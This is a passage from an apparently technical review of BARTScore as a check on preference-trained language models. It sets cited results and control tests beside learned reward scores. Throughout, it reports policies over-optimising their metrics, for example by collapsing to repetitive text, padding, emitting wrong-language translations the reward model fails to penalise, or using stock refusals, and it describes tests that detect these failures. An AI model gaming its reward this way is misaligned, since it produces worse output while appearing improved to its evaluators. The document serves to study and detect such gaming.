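The other repair was to optimise two metrics at once. Training on BLEURT together with either BERTScore or COMET also prevented the collapse, presumably because the hotel review did not score well on both. It is unknown whether either repair would work for BARTScore. Adding a second metric would not help if that metric also scored repetitive text highly.

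To measure the recovery, the team calculated the entropy of the outputs, which is low when many are identical. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to about 96 equally common sentences across the whole test set. Adding either second metric raised the entropy to 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so practically every output was different.

### When BARTScore only observes

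A policy trained only against a reward model would come to exploit BARTScore only by accident or because the reward model favours the same text. The collapse that Yan and colleagues produced therefore does not predict what happens to BARTScore in ordinary preference training.

Their experiment also includes a fairer test of BARTScore as an observer, because they recorded it while training on the other metrics. Training on BLEURT caused severe damage in two directions and moderate damage in a third:

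| Direction, trained on BLEURT | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | BARTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15% | −100% | −435% | −20% |
| English to Chinese | +29% | −97% | −349% | +2% |
| English to Finnish | +2% | −51% | −8% | +1% |

BARTScore fell in German but rose slightly in Chinese, even though the Chinese translations had collapsed almost as badly as the German ones. BARTScore had no influence on the training, yet a team that checked only that score would have concluded that BLEURT training had slightly improved the Chinese translations.

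The result is limited as evidence about chatbots because these three runs used multilingual BART in the faithfulness direction, not bart-large-cnn with an English reference. BLEURT also did not cause a collapse in translations into English, so the English version had no comparable failure to detect. Still, the Chinese result shows that a metric can be an unreliable check even when the model did not train on it.

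A falling BARTScore can also be ambiguous. When the team trained the Chinese-to-English model on COMET, BARTScore fell by 3% and BLEU by 7%, but BLEURT and UniTE, another metric trained on human ratings, rose. The translations may have improved while using different words from the reference. Without human ratings of these translations, the experiment cannot show which metrics were right.

Yan and colleagues also found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to give correlated scores. BERTScore and BLEURT both use BERT or a close relative, and their scores were strongly correlated even where training on BLEURT caused a collapse. BART's separate pretraining is therefore an advantage for BARTScore when the reward model comes from a different family, but it did not prevent the failure in Chinese.

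### When BARTScore selects

BARTScore is no longer an independent check once a team uses it to choose between checkpoints. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and random error gives their average BARTScores a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the ten scores will, on average, be about 0.03 above the true value. A paper that reports this checkpoint's BARTScore on the same prompts will show a gain that does not exist. Choosing the checkpoint on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another removes this bias, but not a systematic bias towards checkpoints that pad or copy.

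Using BARTScore to choose individual answers puts much more optimisation pressure on it, because a separate choice depends on the score for every prompt. In the MixInstruct data discussed earlier, answers chosen this way had an average BARTScore well above that of the answers ChatGPT ranked first. If one candidate in 20 is heavily repetitive and repetition scores well, selection will pick that candidate far more often than chance would.

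Training on the selected answers makes the next model produce more answers of that kind, and the next round selects from those. Minimum risk training does something similar thousands of times, with 12 candidates per sentence, so a rare flaw can become the model's usual output. A team that filters its fine-tuning data by BARTScore should treat the metric as part of the training signal and report results on a different one.

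### Controls to run first

Four easy controls can show whether a BARTScore comparison is likely to be informative. They work best if the team runs them before seeing the policy's result, when it is less tempted to explain away a bad outcome.

Scoring human answers to the same prompts shows whether good answers receive good scores. Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?*, fine-tuned three language models on conversations in which teenagers taught each other algebra. The models' replies had average BARTScores, given the preceding dialogue, of −3.92, −4.33 and −5.62, while the real tutors' replies averaged −6.44. Spoken tutoring is full of false starts and unexpected remarks, which are hard for BART to predict. Abulimiti and colleagues cite the models' scores as evidence of reasonable fluency and quality, but by that standard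 the human tutors' replies were worse than those of all three models.

If human answers score lower than the SFT model's, a further rise in the policy's score may mean only that its answers have become more generic. Making this comparison in the precision and recall directions requires a second human answer for each prompt, because an answer scored against itself would get an inflated score.

Shuffling the references, as described earlier, shows how much of the gap between two models is unrelated to content. The team shuffles the sources instead when scoring in the faithfulness direction. Both models' scores should drop sharply, as scores did for the swapped summaries in the *DiffScore* test.

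To test for repetition, the team can take 100 of the SFT model's answers, add a second copy of the last paragraph to each, and score them again. No reader would prefer the longer versions, so the average should not rise. If it rises by as much as the policy's advantage, that advantage is not evidence of quality. In the recall direction, it is better to add a paragraph from an unrelated answer, to test whether irrelevant text lowers the score. The team can also count repeated phrases in the policy's own answers, since the repetition test matters most if the policy has begun to repeat itself.

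Comparing answers of similar length tests whether the result depends on the policy writing more. The team keeps only the prompts on which the two models' answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%, and compares BARTScores on those. If the policy's lead disappears, length is a likely explanation. But the prompts on which the policy still writes short answers may also be the ones where training changed it least, leaving little improvement to find. The paper should state how many prompts remained, because a much more verbose policy may leave very few.

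## Reading BARTScore beside a reward score

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports BARTScore and a held-out reward score for the same aligned models, along with BLEU, ratings from an LLM judge and a small human comparison. Readers can therefore see where the two scores disagree and which of them the other evidence supports. The results need careful reading because the paper rescales BARTScore, uses references generated by ChatGPT and includes one row with inconsistent numbers.

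### How the evaluation works

DEFT (distribution-guided efficient fine-tuning) is an addition to existing preference-training methods. It counts how often each token occurs in the preferred answers and in the rejected answers, then subtracts the second set of frequencies from the first. A token that is more common in preferred answers gets a positive value $Q(i)$. The method multiplies each value by $\bar{p}(i)$, the average log-probability that the model gives to that token, and adds up the results:

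$$\mathcal{R}_Q = \sum_i Q(i) \, \bar{p}(i)$$

The team trained only on the 5% of examples with the lowest $\mathcal{R}_Q$ and added $\mathcal{R}_Q$ to the training objective. This cut training time from about 49 hours to just over three.

The base model is Llama3-8B, and the team applied DEFT to two methods, DPO and PRO. PRO comes from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, and learns from $n$ answers to each prompt, ranked from best (number 1) to worst (number $n$). In its basic form, it minimises

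$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \left[ \log \left( e^{a_k} + e^{a_{k+1}} + \dots + e^{a_n} \right) - a_k \right] + w \, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

Here $a_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy gives to answer $k$. The sum compares the best answer with all the others, then drops it and compares the second-best with the rest, and so on. The last term, with weight $w$, trains the policy to reproduce the top answer. $a_k$ has the same form as BARTScore but uses the policy's own probabilities, so PRO does not optimise BARTScore.

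The evaluation also follows Song and colleagues. It uses HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations, each with two possible replies, one of which human annotators preferred. One of its four subsets concerns harmlessness and the other three helpfulness. A second training set adds a ChatGPT reply to each prompt, so three replies are ranked. One reward model scores and sorts the training replies, and another scores the trained models' replies to the test prompts.

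Fang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *CLHA*, used the same arrangement for another alignment method, with both reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Judging by their names, the models are versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters. The larger one counts as a held-out reward model because it did not sort the training data. But two models from the same developer and model family have probably learned from overlapping preference data, so they may share errors. BARTScore is a good addition here because BART has no such connection to the training signal.

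The two earlier papers checked text quality with BLEU, and DEFT reports both BLEU and BARTScore. DEFT describes BARTScore only as the score between the replies and the reference texts, and doesn't specify the scoring direction or the checkpoint. All the models were limited to 128 tokens per reply, which prevents excessively long replies but may have cut some off midway.

### From percentages back to BARTScores

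Song and colleagues passed the evaluation reward through a sigmoid function so that a few extreme values would not dominate the average. Zhu and colleagues did the same to BARTScore, to make comparison easier. The sigmoid turns a raw score $s$ into $p$, and the second formula reverses it:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} \qquad s = \ln \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

A printed BARTScore of 3.85% corresponds to a raw score of about −3.22, and 3.62% to about −3.28. Since a raw BARTScore cannot exceed zero, the highest possible percentage is 50%. For scores this low, the percentage is close to the probability BART gave the typical token, which is 4.0% at −3.22.

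The conversion is exact for one answer but not necessarily for an average. Suppose a model's two answers score −2 and −5. The raw average is −3.5, but the percentages are 11.9% and 0.7%, and their average of 6.3% converts back to −2.7. A second model that scores −3 on both answers has a better raw average but a lower percentage, 4.7%. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on whether the team applied the sigmoid before or after averaging.

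Most of DEFT's totals suggest that the team averaged the raw scores before applying the sigmoid. Llama3-8B-Instruct, for example, has 3.06% on the harmlessness prompts and 3.74% on the helpfulness prompts. Averaging those percentages, weighted by the number of prompts, gives 3.56%, while averaging the raw scores first gives 3.54%, the figure in the paper. At least two other rows fit applying the sigmoid first, so the raw values below are approximate.

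### Where the scores agree and disagree

| Model | Training data | BLEU | BARTScore | Approximate raw BARTScore | Reward | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | original | 16.30 | 1.93% | −3.93 | 53.42% | |
| PRO | original | 16.87 | 1.98% | −3.90 | 55.29% | |
| DPO | original | 25.33 | 2.56% | −3.64 | 57.72% | |
| SFT | augmented | 34.06 | 3.85% | −3.22 | 69.60% | 5.58 |
| PRO | augmented | 33.50 | 3.62% | −3.28 | 69.69% | 5.27 |
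| DPO | augmented | 33.23 | 4.00% | −3.18 | 70.61% | 5.55 |
| PRO with DEFT | augmented | 34.15 | 3.69% | −3.26 | 71.93% | 5.54 |
| DPO with DEFT | augmented | 35.49 | 4.10% | −3.15 | 72.67% | 7.53 |
| ChatGPT | | 68.60 | 11.41% | −2.05 | 74.54% | |

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. GPT-4 rated the answers out of 10, and the figures are averages of three rounds.

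On the original data, PRO and DPO both beat the SFT model on reward and BARTScore. On the augmented data, PRO matched the SFT model on reward but scored lower on BARTScore and MT-Bench. Judging by reward alone, a reader would conclude that PRO had made no difference, but the lower scores on the other two measures suggest that it did some harm.

DPO is an exception to this pattern. Its BARTScore and reward were both higher than the SFT model's, but its MT-Bench score was practically the same. Its BLEU score fell, so even the two reference-based metrics moved in opposite directions.

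PRO with DEFT is the clearest case of the two scores moving in opposite directions. Its reward was 2.3 points higher than the SFT model's, but its BARTScore was lower. The two models scored level on MT-Bench, so GPT-4's grades on those questions reflected neither the gain in reward nor the loss in BARTScore.

Across the five models trained on the augmented data, BARTScore put nine of the ten pairs in the same order as MT-Bench, and the reward score put six in that order. Most of that difference comes from three models that are within 0.04 points of one another on MT-Bench, so their order is close to arbitrary. Without the pairs among those three, BARTScore and the reward score differ only on one pair, where the reward score placed PRO above the SFT model by 0.09 points. MT-Bench also uses different prompts, many of which test reasoning or coding, so a good score there does not establish which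 model gives better replies to HH-RLHF prompts.

The comparison between PRO and the SFT model depends on a row that contains errors. PRO's total BLEU on the augmented data is given as 33.50, the same as its BLEU on the helpfulness prompts alone, but its BLEU on the harmlessness prompts was only 29.40, so the total should be about 32.4. The same row, including the wrong total, appears in another table as the result for PRO with $\mathcal{R}_Q$ but without data filtering. One of the two is probably a copy, and the paper doesn't make clear which experiment produced the numbers. PRO's MT-Bench scores by subject also average 5.11 rather than the printed 5.27, though both figures are below the SFT model's. Readers could resolve this kind of problem in minutes if per-prompt scores were published.

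Human annotators compared replies to 500 prompts, 125 from each subset, without knowing which method had produced which reply. On the harmlessness prompts, DPO with DEFT had a lower reward than plain DPO (71.45% against 74.23%) but a higher BARTScore (3.95% against 3.88%) and a higher BLEU. The annotators chose the DEFT version more often than the plain one, although they called many pairs ties. BARTScore therefore agreed with the annotators where the held-out reward model did not. However, the raw difference in BARTScore was only about 0.02, and the references could also explain it.

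### References written by ChatGPT

ChatGPT's BARTScore of 11.41% is nearly three times that of the best fine-tuned model. Zhu and colleagues used ChatGPT to improve some of the original reference answers, which they considered unreasonable, and they note that this partly explains ChatGPT's strong results. Its BARTScore therefore largely measures how closely its replies resemble other text from ChatGPT.

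The earlier PRO paper gives an idea of how much the references affect the score. Song and colleagues scored ChatGPT's replies against the original references and got a BLEU of 22.56, about the same as their fine-tuned models. With the ChatGPT-made references in DEFT, the figure was 68.60.

The problem extends to the trained models, because the augmented training set also contains replies from ChatGPT. Switching from the original to the augmented data raised the SFT model's BARTScore by about 0.7 raw points, more than ten times the largest gain any preference method achieved over SFT on the augmented data. Some of that increase probably reflects better replies, since ChatGPT's were good examples to learn from, but a model that had learned only ChatGPT's phrasing would also have scored higher. When Song and colleagues used the original references, adding ChatGPT's replies raised PRO's BLEU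 by just 1.5 points. In DEFT, adding them roughly doubled PRO's BLEU, although the base models also differ.

Refusals show how shared phrasing could affect the score. A model trained with DEFT used the word "sorry" 476 more times in its replies than a model trained by the same method without DEFT. It also used "cannot" 364 more times and "Sure" less often. Zhu and colleagues illustrate DEFT's improvement with a reply that begins "I'm sorry, I cannot provide information". Fang and colleagues print a very similar refusal from a model they trained on ChatGPT's replies. If the references refuse in the same words, the rise in BARTScore on the harmlessness prompts may come from a stock apology as well as better judgement about what to refuse.

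Comparing models trained on the same data reduces this bias but does not remove it. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the top-ranked reply, which in the augmented data will often be ChatGPT's. PRO also teaches the model to tell replies apart, which could move its style away from ChatGPT's. PRO's lower BARTScore may mean only that its replies resemble the references less. MT-Bench suggests a real loss of quality, but its judge, GPT-4, may also favour a style like ChatGPT's, so the agreement between MT-Bench and BARTScore is weaker evidence of that loss than it seems.

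A team can test for this by scoring the same replies against a second set of references, written by people or by a model that contributed nothing to the training data. If the policy still leads the SFT model, phrasing borrowed from ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the lead.

### Summaries with human-written references

Summarisation avoids part of this problem, because people wrote the references and the source limits what a good answer can contain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Alignment Training for Large Language Models*, report raw BARTScores for summaries of Reddit posts, using a random tenth of a test set of 6,553 posts. Their method, HBAT, alternates between supervised examples and preference training, and limits changes to the parameters that the other kind of training relied on most. The results for LLaMA2-13B include human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

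| Model | BARTScore | Reward | GPT-4 win rate against the reference | Human rating, accuracy | Human rating, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −5.12 | 4.01 | 57.9% | 4.91 | 5.13 |
| PPO | −3.96 | 5.55 | 71.7% | 4.63 | 5.16 |
| DPO | −5.39 | 4.55 | 69.4% | 4.45 | 5.27 |
| HBAT with PPO | −3.51 | 6.41 | 78.8% | 4.83 | 5.69 |
| HBAT with DPO | −4.05 | 5.40 | 74.9% | 5.01 | 5.49 |

Reward, BARTScore and the GPT-4 win rate all rose by large amounts after PPO. The overall human rating rose by only 0.03, and the human ratings for accuracy and coverage of the post fell. Agreement among the three automatic measures therefore did not guarantee an improvement that people would notice.

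DPO raised the reward and the win rate but lowered BARTScore by 0.27. People rated its summaries slightly better overall but clearly less accurate. PPO also reduced accuracy, yet it raised BARTScore by more than a point. So although DPO's lower BARTScore might reflect its inaccuracies, the team could not have relied on BARTScore alone to detect the loss of accuracy.

Ranking the five models by reward, using the same reward model that PPO trained against, puts eight of the ten pairs in the same order as the overall human ratings. BARTScore does so for seven pairs and the GPT-4 win rate for nine. With so few models, these figures are nearly equal, but they give no reason to trust BARTScore over the reward score when the two conflict.

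In the 7-billion-parameter models, however, DPO raised BARTScore from −5.46 to −5.13, along with the reward and the win rate. The same training method can evidently move BARTScore in either direction on the same task, so a team cannot assume that a result for one model size will hold for another.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Prior Constraints-based Reward Model Training for Aligning Large Language Models*, also used BARTScore for summaries of Reddit posts. For general dialogue, both papers used LLM judges instead, which is sensible because a single reference represents the possible replies poorly. Zhou and colleagues explain that standard training pushes the scores of better and worse answers apart without limit, so a reward model may give very different scores to two similar answers. A one-point gain in reward therefore has no fixed meaning and isn't directly comparable to a one-point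 gain in BARTScore.

Some papers use perplexity as the likelihood check instead. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports the reward score for Reddit summaries beside their perplexity under the SFT model and their average length. Perplexity is $e$ raised to minus the average log-probability, so a low value means that the text is predictable under the SFT model. Low perplexity is a reasonable sign of fluency, but the check is less independent than BARTScore because the drift penalty already uses the SFT model's probabilities. Average length is worth reporting whichever check is used.

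### Over-optimisation that a second metric caught

A translation study shows more directly how a second score can expose over-optimisation. In *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a quality estimation model as the reward model. It predicts how people would rate a translation using the source sentence but no reference translation. The policy produced eight candidates for each sentence, and the team fine-tuned it on the one with the highest reward. They repeated this for 10 or 20 rounds and tracked quality with two reference-based metrics, BLEURT and COMET.

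In one experiment, they trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to translate between English, Ukrainian and Czech. The reward kept rising, while average BLEURT on the test set fell from 59.4 to 41.4. They inspected the outputs and found many in the wrong language, which the reward model had failed to penalise. For a Chinese sentence about drinking whisky, it gave a correct English translation 2.84, a German one 4.58, and an English version with an added list of advice about responsible drinking 5.60.

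The average COMET score rose from 71.2 to 73.6 despite the collapse. He and colleagues suggest that COMET, like the reward model, fails to detect output in the wrong language because the two models are similar. They also note that the available metrics and quality estimation models are mostly trained on the same collection of human ratings.

The results for individual language pairs were more informative:

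| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | COMET before | COMET after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 83.1 | 85.2 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 71.1 | 64.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 73.2 | 70.5 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 |

One translation direction improved on both metrics. COMET fell in two of the three directions that counted as failures on BLEURT, but its large rise from Czech to Ukrainian outweighed those losses in the average. A team that compares only overall averages can miss declines that its second metric shows in individual directions.

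The team then excluded candidates that were in the wrong language or were implausibly long or short for their source. With this filter, average BLEURT rose to 65.9 instead of falling. This supports their diagnosis, though they warn that invented content is harder to detect with simple rules. They also had professional translators compare a filtered model with the SFT model for translation between English and Chinese, because they no longer trusted the metrics alone.

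This evidence supports using a second metric, but it doesn't show that the metric should be BARTScore. BLEURT failed badly as a training target in the experiments by Yan and colleagues, but it was useful here because it did not give high scores to the errors that the policy had learned to make.

BLEU was a similar warning sign in the work on PRO. When Song and colleagues removed the term that trains the policy to reproduce the best answer, the held-out reward on harmlessness prompts rose from 62.96% to 67.20%, while BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94. They had included the term to stop the policy from raising its reward by producing worse text. Good answers worded differently from the reference can also lower BLEU, and they did not report human ratings of the altered model. But a fall of more than 40% is a strong reason to read the outputs before accepting the reward score.

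### Testing whether a difference is real

Before interpreting a rise or fall, a team needs to know whether it could have come from the choice of test prompts. DEFT reports no confidence intervals, but a rough calculation shows why they matter. Suppose the difference between PRO and the SFT model on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 1 point in raw BARTScore and 10 points in reward. With 8,552 test prompts, the standard error of the average difference would be about 0.011 for BARTScore and 0.11 for reward. The BARTScore gap of 0.06 would then be nearly six standard errors, while the reward gap of 0.09 would be less than one. This would be strong evidence that PRO's BARTScore is lower on prompts of this kind, though by a very small amount, but its reward would be indistinguishable from the SFT model's.

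A paired bootstrap provides this information without any assumption about how the scores are distributed:

1. For each prompt, subtract the SFT model's BARTScore from the policy's, and do the same for the reward.
2. Draw as many prompts as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all. Keep both differences for every prompt drawn.
3. Average each difference over the drawn prompts.
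4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 some 10,000 times. The range between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages is a 95% confidence interval.

Pairing matters because some references are hard to predict from any answer, which lowers both models' scores. If each model's scores have a standard deviation $\sigma$ and the correlation between them is $\rho$, the standard error of the mean difference over $N$ prompts is

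$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)}{N}}$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $\rho = 0.8$ and 500 prompts, the standard error of the paired difference is 0.028. Treating the two sets of scores as unrelated would give 0.063. A difference of 0.064 is therefore significant in the paired analysis but only about one standard error in the unpaired one.

If each bootstrap sample uses the same prompts for both scores, the team can also count how often a combined result recurs, such as a higher reward with a lower BARTScore. If this result appears in 97% of the samples, it is unlikely to depend on a few prompts. If it appears in 60%, the team should describe at least one of the scores as unchanged. When several test prompts come from the same conversation, the bootstrap should draw whole conversations, because scores within a conversation are not independent.

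The interval covers only variation from the choice of prompts. It leaves out variation between training runs, which can be large and is best measured with a second run using a different random seed. It also does not correct a bias towards one model's style, such as the bias that references written by ChatGPT can introduce.

### The four possible results

The table assumes that both changes are relative to the same baseline and that their confidence intervals exclude zero.

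| Reward | BARTScore | Example | Possible explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | PPO on Reddit summaries (Wang and colleagues) | Answers improved; both scores favour the same padding, copying or stock phrases; training data and references share an author | Run the control tests and length matching, rescore against references from another author, then have people compare a random sample |
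| Rises | Falls | The 13-billion-parameter DPO model on the same task | Over-optimisation; a change of style; good content that the references lack; a loss of accuracy that the reward model overlooks | Have people compare the answers with the largest disagreements, rating accuracy separately, and repeat on earlier checkpoints |
| Falls | Rises | DPO with DEFT against plain DPO on harmlessness prompts (Zhu and colleagues) | An improvement that the reward model misses; closer imitation of the references; more generic answers or stock refusals | Compare refusal rates, change the references and add a reward model from another developer |
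| Falls | Falls | Preference training mixed into supervised fine-tuning (Wang and colleagues) | Failed training; broken or truncated outputs; a wrong prompt format; unusual but good answers | Read 50 outputs and check the settings, then compare with the baseline through people or an LLM judge |

In the last row's example, mixing a preference objective into supervised fine-tuning clearly failed. On the 13-billion-parameter model, it lowered the reward from 4.01 to 2.53, BARTScore from −5.12 to −5.97, and the GPT-4 win rate from 57.9% to 29.0%.

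If one score changes and the other's interval includes zero, the result fits none of these rows. If BARTScore stays flat while the reward rises, the policy may have improved in ways BARTScore cannot detect, or the test set may be too small. The width of the interval helps distinguish these cases. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 rules out any sizeable change in the score, while one from −0.2 to 0.2 rules out very little.

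An average can also hide opposite changes, as it did for COMET. A team can sort the individual prompts into the same four groups and see whether one kind of request dominates a group. If most of the prompts with higher reward and lower BARTScore are requests for advice, the references are a likely cause. If most are requests to summarise a document, over-optimisation or a loss of accuracy is more plausible, and those answers should go to human raters first. Raters also need a separate random sample, because prompts chosen because the two scores disagree cannot show which model is better overall.

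These human evaluations need more comparisons than one might expect, because people often see no difference between replies. When Song and colleagues asked annotators to compare PRO's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset, 56% of the judgements were ties. At that rate, only 44 of every 100 comparisons produce a winner, and a model has to win about 65% of those to distinguish the result from chance.

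## BARTScore compared with learned reward models

If a policy beats its SFT model by one point of reward and one point of BARTScore, only the reward gap predicts how often people would choose the policy's answer over the SFT model's.

Most reward models learn from pairs of answers under the Bradley–Terry model. For a prompt $x$, the probability that people prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)} + e^{r(x,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big)$$

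where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. For each labelled pair, training minimises

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r(x,\,\text{rejected}) - r(x,\,\text{chosen})}\right)$$

A pair contributes 0.31 to this loss if the chosen answer leads by 1, and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

These formulas depend only on the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a prompt would change no prediction, so a reward of 3 on one prompt and 1 on another does not show that the first answer is better. The reward percentages in DEFT are also not win rates, because DEFT applies the sigmoid to single scores instead of differences.

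An average gap can also be misleading. If the policy leads by 4 on half the prompts and trails by 2 on the other half, its average lead is 1, which would imply a 73% win rate, but the predicted win rate is 55%. A team that wants a win rate should convert each prompt's gap to a probability before averaging. The result's accuracy still depends on the reward model's calibration, meaning how well its predicted probabilities match people's choices.

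A BARTScore gap of 1 means that the typical token is about 2.7 times as probable in one answer as in the other. To relate it to preferences, a team can fit a formula to its own human comparisons:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(k\,(B_a - B_b) + c\,(\ell_a - \ell_b)\big)$$

Here $B$ is the BARTScore, $\ell$ is the answer's length, and $k$ and $c$ are the fitted constants. If length has no effect and people choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time when the gap is 0.5, then $k$ is about 0.81, and they would choose it about 69% of the time when the gap is 1. If $k$ falls to nearly zero once the formula includes length, BARTScore predicted people's choices only because it was correlated with length.

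Fitting two constants to the labellers' judgements turns BARTScore into a very small reward model. Two constants cannot reflect many of the labellers' habits, but the team should still fit them on different prompts from the ones used for its reported results. *MetaMetrics* (2024) goes further, using human ratings to combine several existing metrics into one.

### Practical differences

| | BARTScore | Learned reward model |
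|---|---|---|
| Training data | General text, plus summaries or paraphrases for some checkpoints | Comparisons between answers, made by people or AI |
| Reference | Needed, except for faithfulness | Not needed |
| Helpfulness | Measured only through the source or reference | Measured directly, if the preference data cover the request |
| Harmlessness | Measured only if the reference handles the request well | Measured directly, by one developer's standards |
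| Reproducibility | Public checkpoints, but many settings to report | Good for public models, impossible for private ones |
| Typical errors | Low scores for good answers unlike the reference, high scores for predictable padding | High scores for length, confidence and flattery |

BARTScore needs much less hardware to run. *AutoMetrics* (2025), which builds evaluators automatically, draws on a bank of metrics that includes BARTScore and reward models with 3, 27 and 70 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up about 140 gigabytes of memory, while BART takes up less than one. But smaller reward models can also be accurate, as the benchmark results below show.

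The difference between BARTScore and reward models is harder to work around when measuring harmlessness. Whether a model should refuse a request depends on the product and its developer's policy. A reward model can learn that policy from examples, while BARTScore can reflect it only through the references. However, a reward model trained on one company's rules may inaccurately score a language model trained to follow another's.

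### How accurate reward models are

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested more than 100 reward models on 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts came from real conversations and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. In five of the six domains, a reward model succeeds if it gives the one correct answer a higher score than three incorrect ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These are the results for two reward models and two LLM judges, in per cent:

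| Evaluator | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion parameters | 76.5 | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 as judge | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

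Reward models were best at safety and at recognising answers that stay on topic ("focus"). They did poorly on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in mathematics. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better.

The "ties" domain covers questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores, both well above the score of any wrong answer. BARTScore with the single reference "red" would probably fail this test, because nothing in that reference makes "green" likely.

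Reward models do less well when both answers come from the same language model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, sampled 32 answers to each of 2,555 questions whose answers a program could check, then paired correct answers with incorrect ones. Averaged over five subjects, the best reward model chose the correct answer 69% of the time and the best LLM judge 68%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, no reward model exceeded 59%. Always choosing the longer answer was right 46% of the time overall and 31% of the time on programming problems.

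A high benchmark score does not guarantee a useful reward model. Frick and colleagues trained language models against several reward models and had Chatbot Arena users compare the resulting policies. Among top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce policies that users liked less. Malik and colleagues designed RewardBench 2 partly to better predict how well trained policies perform, but they found that training can be much less effective when the reward model and the policy come from different model families. These findings concern reward models used for training. For a held-out reward model, accuracy on the policy's own outputs matters more than benchmark rank.

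### Direct tests of BARTScore on preferences

The main results of both benchmarks cover reward models and LLM judges but not BARTScore. In the closest direct test, an older paper called *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) measured how often each of 12 metrics gave the higher score to the answer people preferred. They used 3,478 comparisons from their own experts and from two earlier studies, WebGPT and Hurdles. They also made a small reward model by training Longformer, which has 176 million parameters, on other WebGPT comparisons.

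| Comparisons | Pairs | BARTScore | Longformer | Longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 129 | 60% | 67% | 68% |
| WebGPT, human against model | 637 | 57% | 62% | 52% |
| WebGPT, model against model | 1,923 | 49% | 59% | 57% |
| Hurdles, human against model | 419 | 58% | 60% | 61% |
| Hurdles, model against model | 370 | 55% | 62% | 48% |

On average, weighted by the number of pairs, BARTScore agreed with people 53% of the time, Longformer 60%, and always choosing the longer answer 56%. The experts agreed with one another about 80% of the time. Comparisons between two models are the most relevant to comparing a policy with its SFT model, and BARTScore did no better than guessing on the larger of the two sets of such comparisons.

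The test used BARTScore without a reference. Xu and colleagues appear to have had BART predict the question from the answer, which measures relevance and is not one of BARTScore's usual directions. This did not separate the answers, probably because two answers from competent models are usually both relevant. BARTScore might do better with good references.

*TIGERScore* (Jiang, Li et al., 2023) tested BARTScore with and without references on nine models' answers to 500 requests. The paper's own metric is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on 42,000 error analyses, most of them written by GPT-4. The metric lists the errors in an answer, explains each one and subtracts a penalty for it.

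| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore, ParaBank2 version | yes | 0.261 |
| BARTScore, bart-large-cnn | yes | 0.247 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.359 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.356 |
| BARTScore, bart-large-cnn | no | 0.191 |
| BARTScore, ParaBank2 version | no | 0.043 |
| TIGERScore, 13 billion parameters | no | 0.418 |
| GPT-4 as judge | no | 0.495 |

If ties are ignored, these correlations mean that BARTScore with a reference ordered about 63% of pairs correctly, TIGERScore 71% and GPT-4 75%. Without a reference, the ParaBank2 version ordered only 52% correctly. That version was trained to restate its input, and a good answer seldom restates the request.

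BLEU beat BARTScore here but trailed it on MixInstruct, so the ranking of the conventional metrics seems to depend on the test set. The scoring direction is also unclear, because the text describes predicting the hypothesis from the reference but the results table labels it the other way round.

Jiang, Li and colleagues criticise likelihood metrics for not locating errors or explaining scores. The first criticism is too strong, because the log-probability of each token can show where an answer becomes improbable, as with "Jerry" in the translation example. But BARTScore cannot explain why a word is wrong. TIGERScore does explain errors, although experts rated only 71% of its analyses positively, and it takes about 0.2 seconds per answer.

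### How policies can exploit each score

Padding can raise both a reward model's score and BARTScore. The reward model gets its length bias from the preference data, and BARTScore gets its own from averaging over tokens, including the predictable ones that padding adds.

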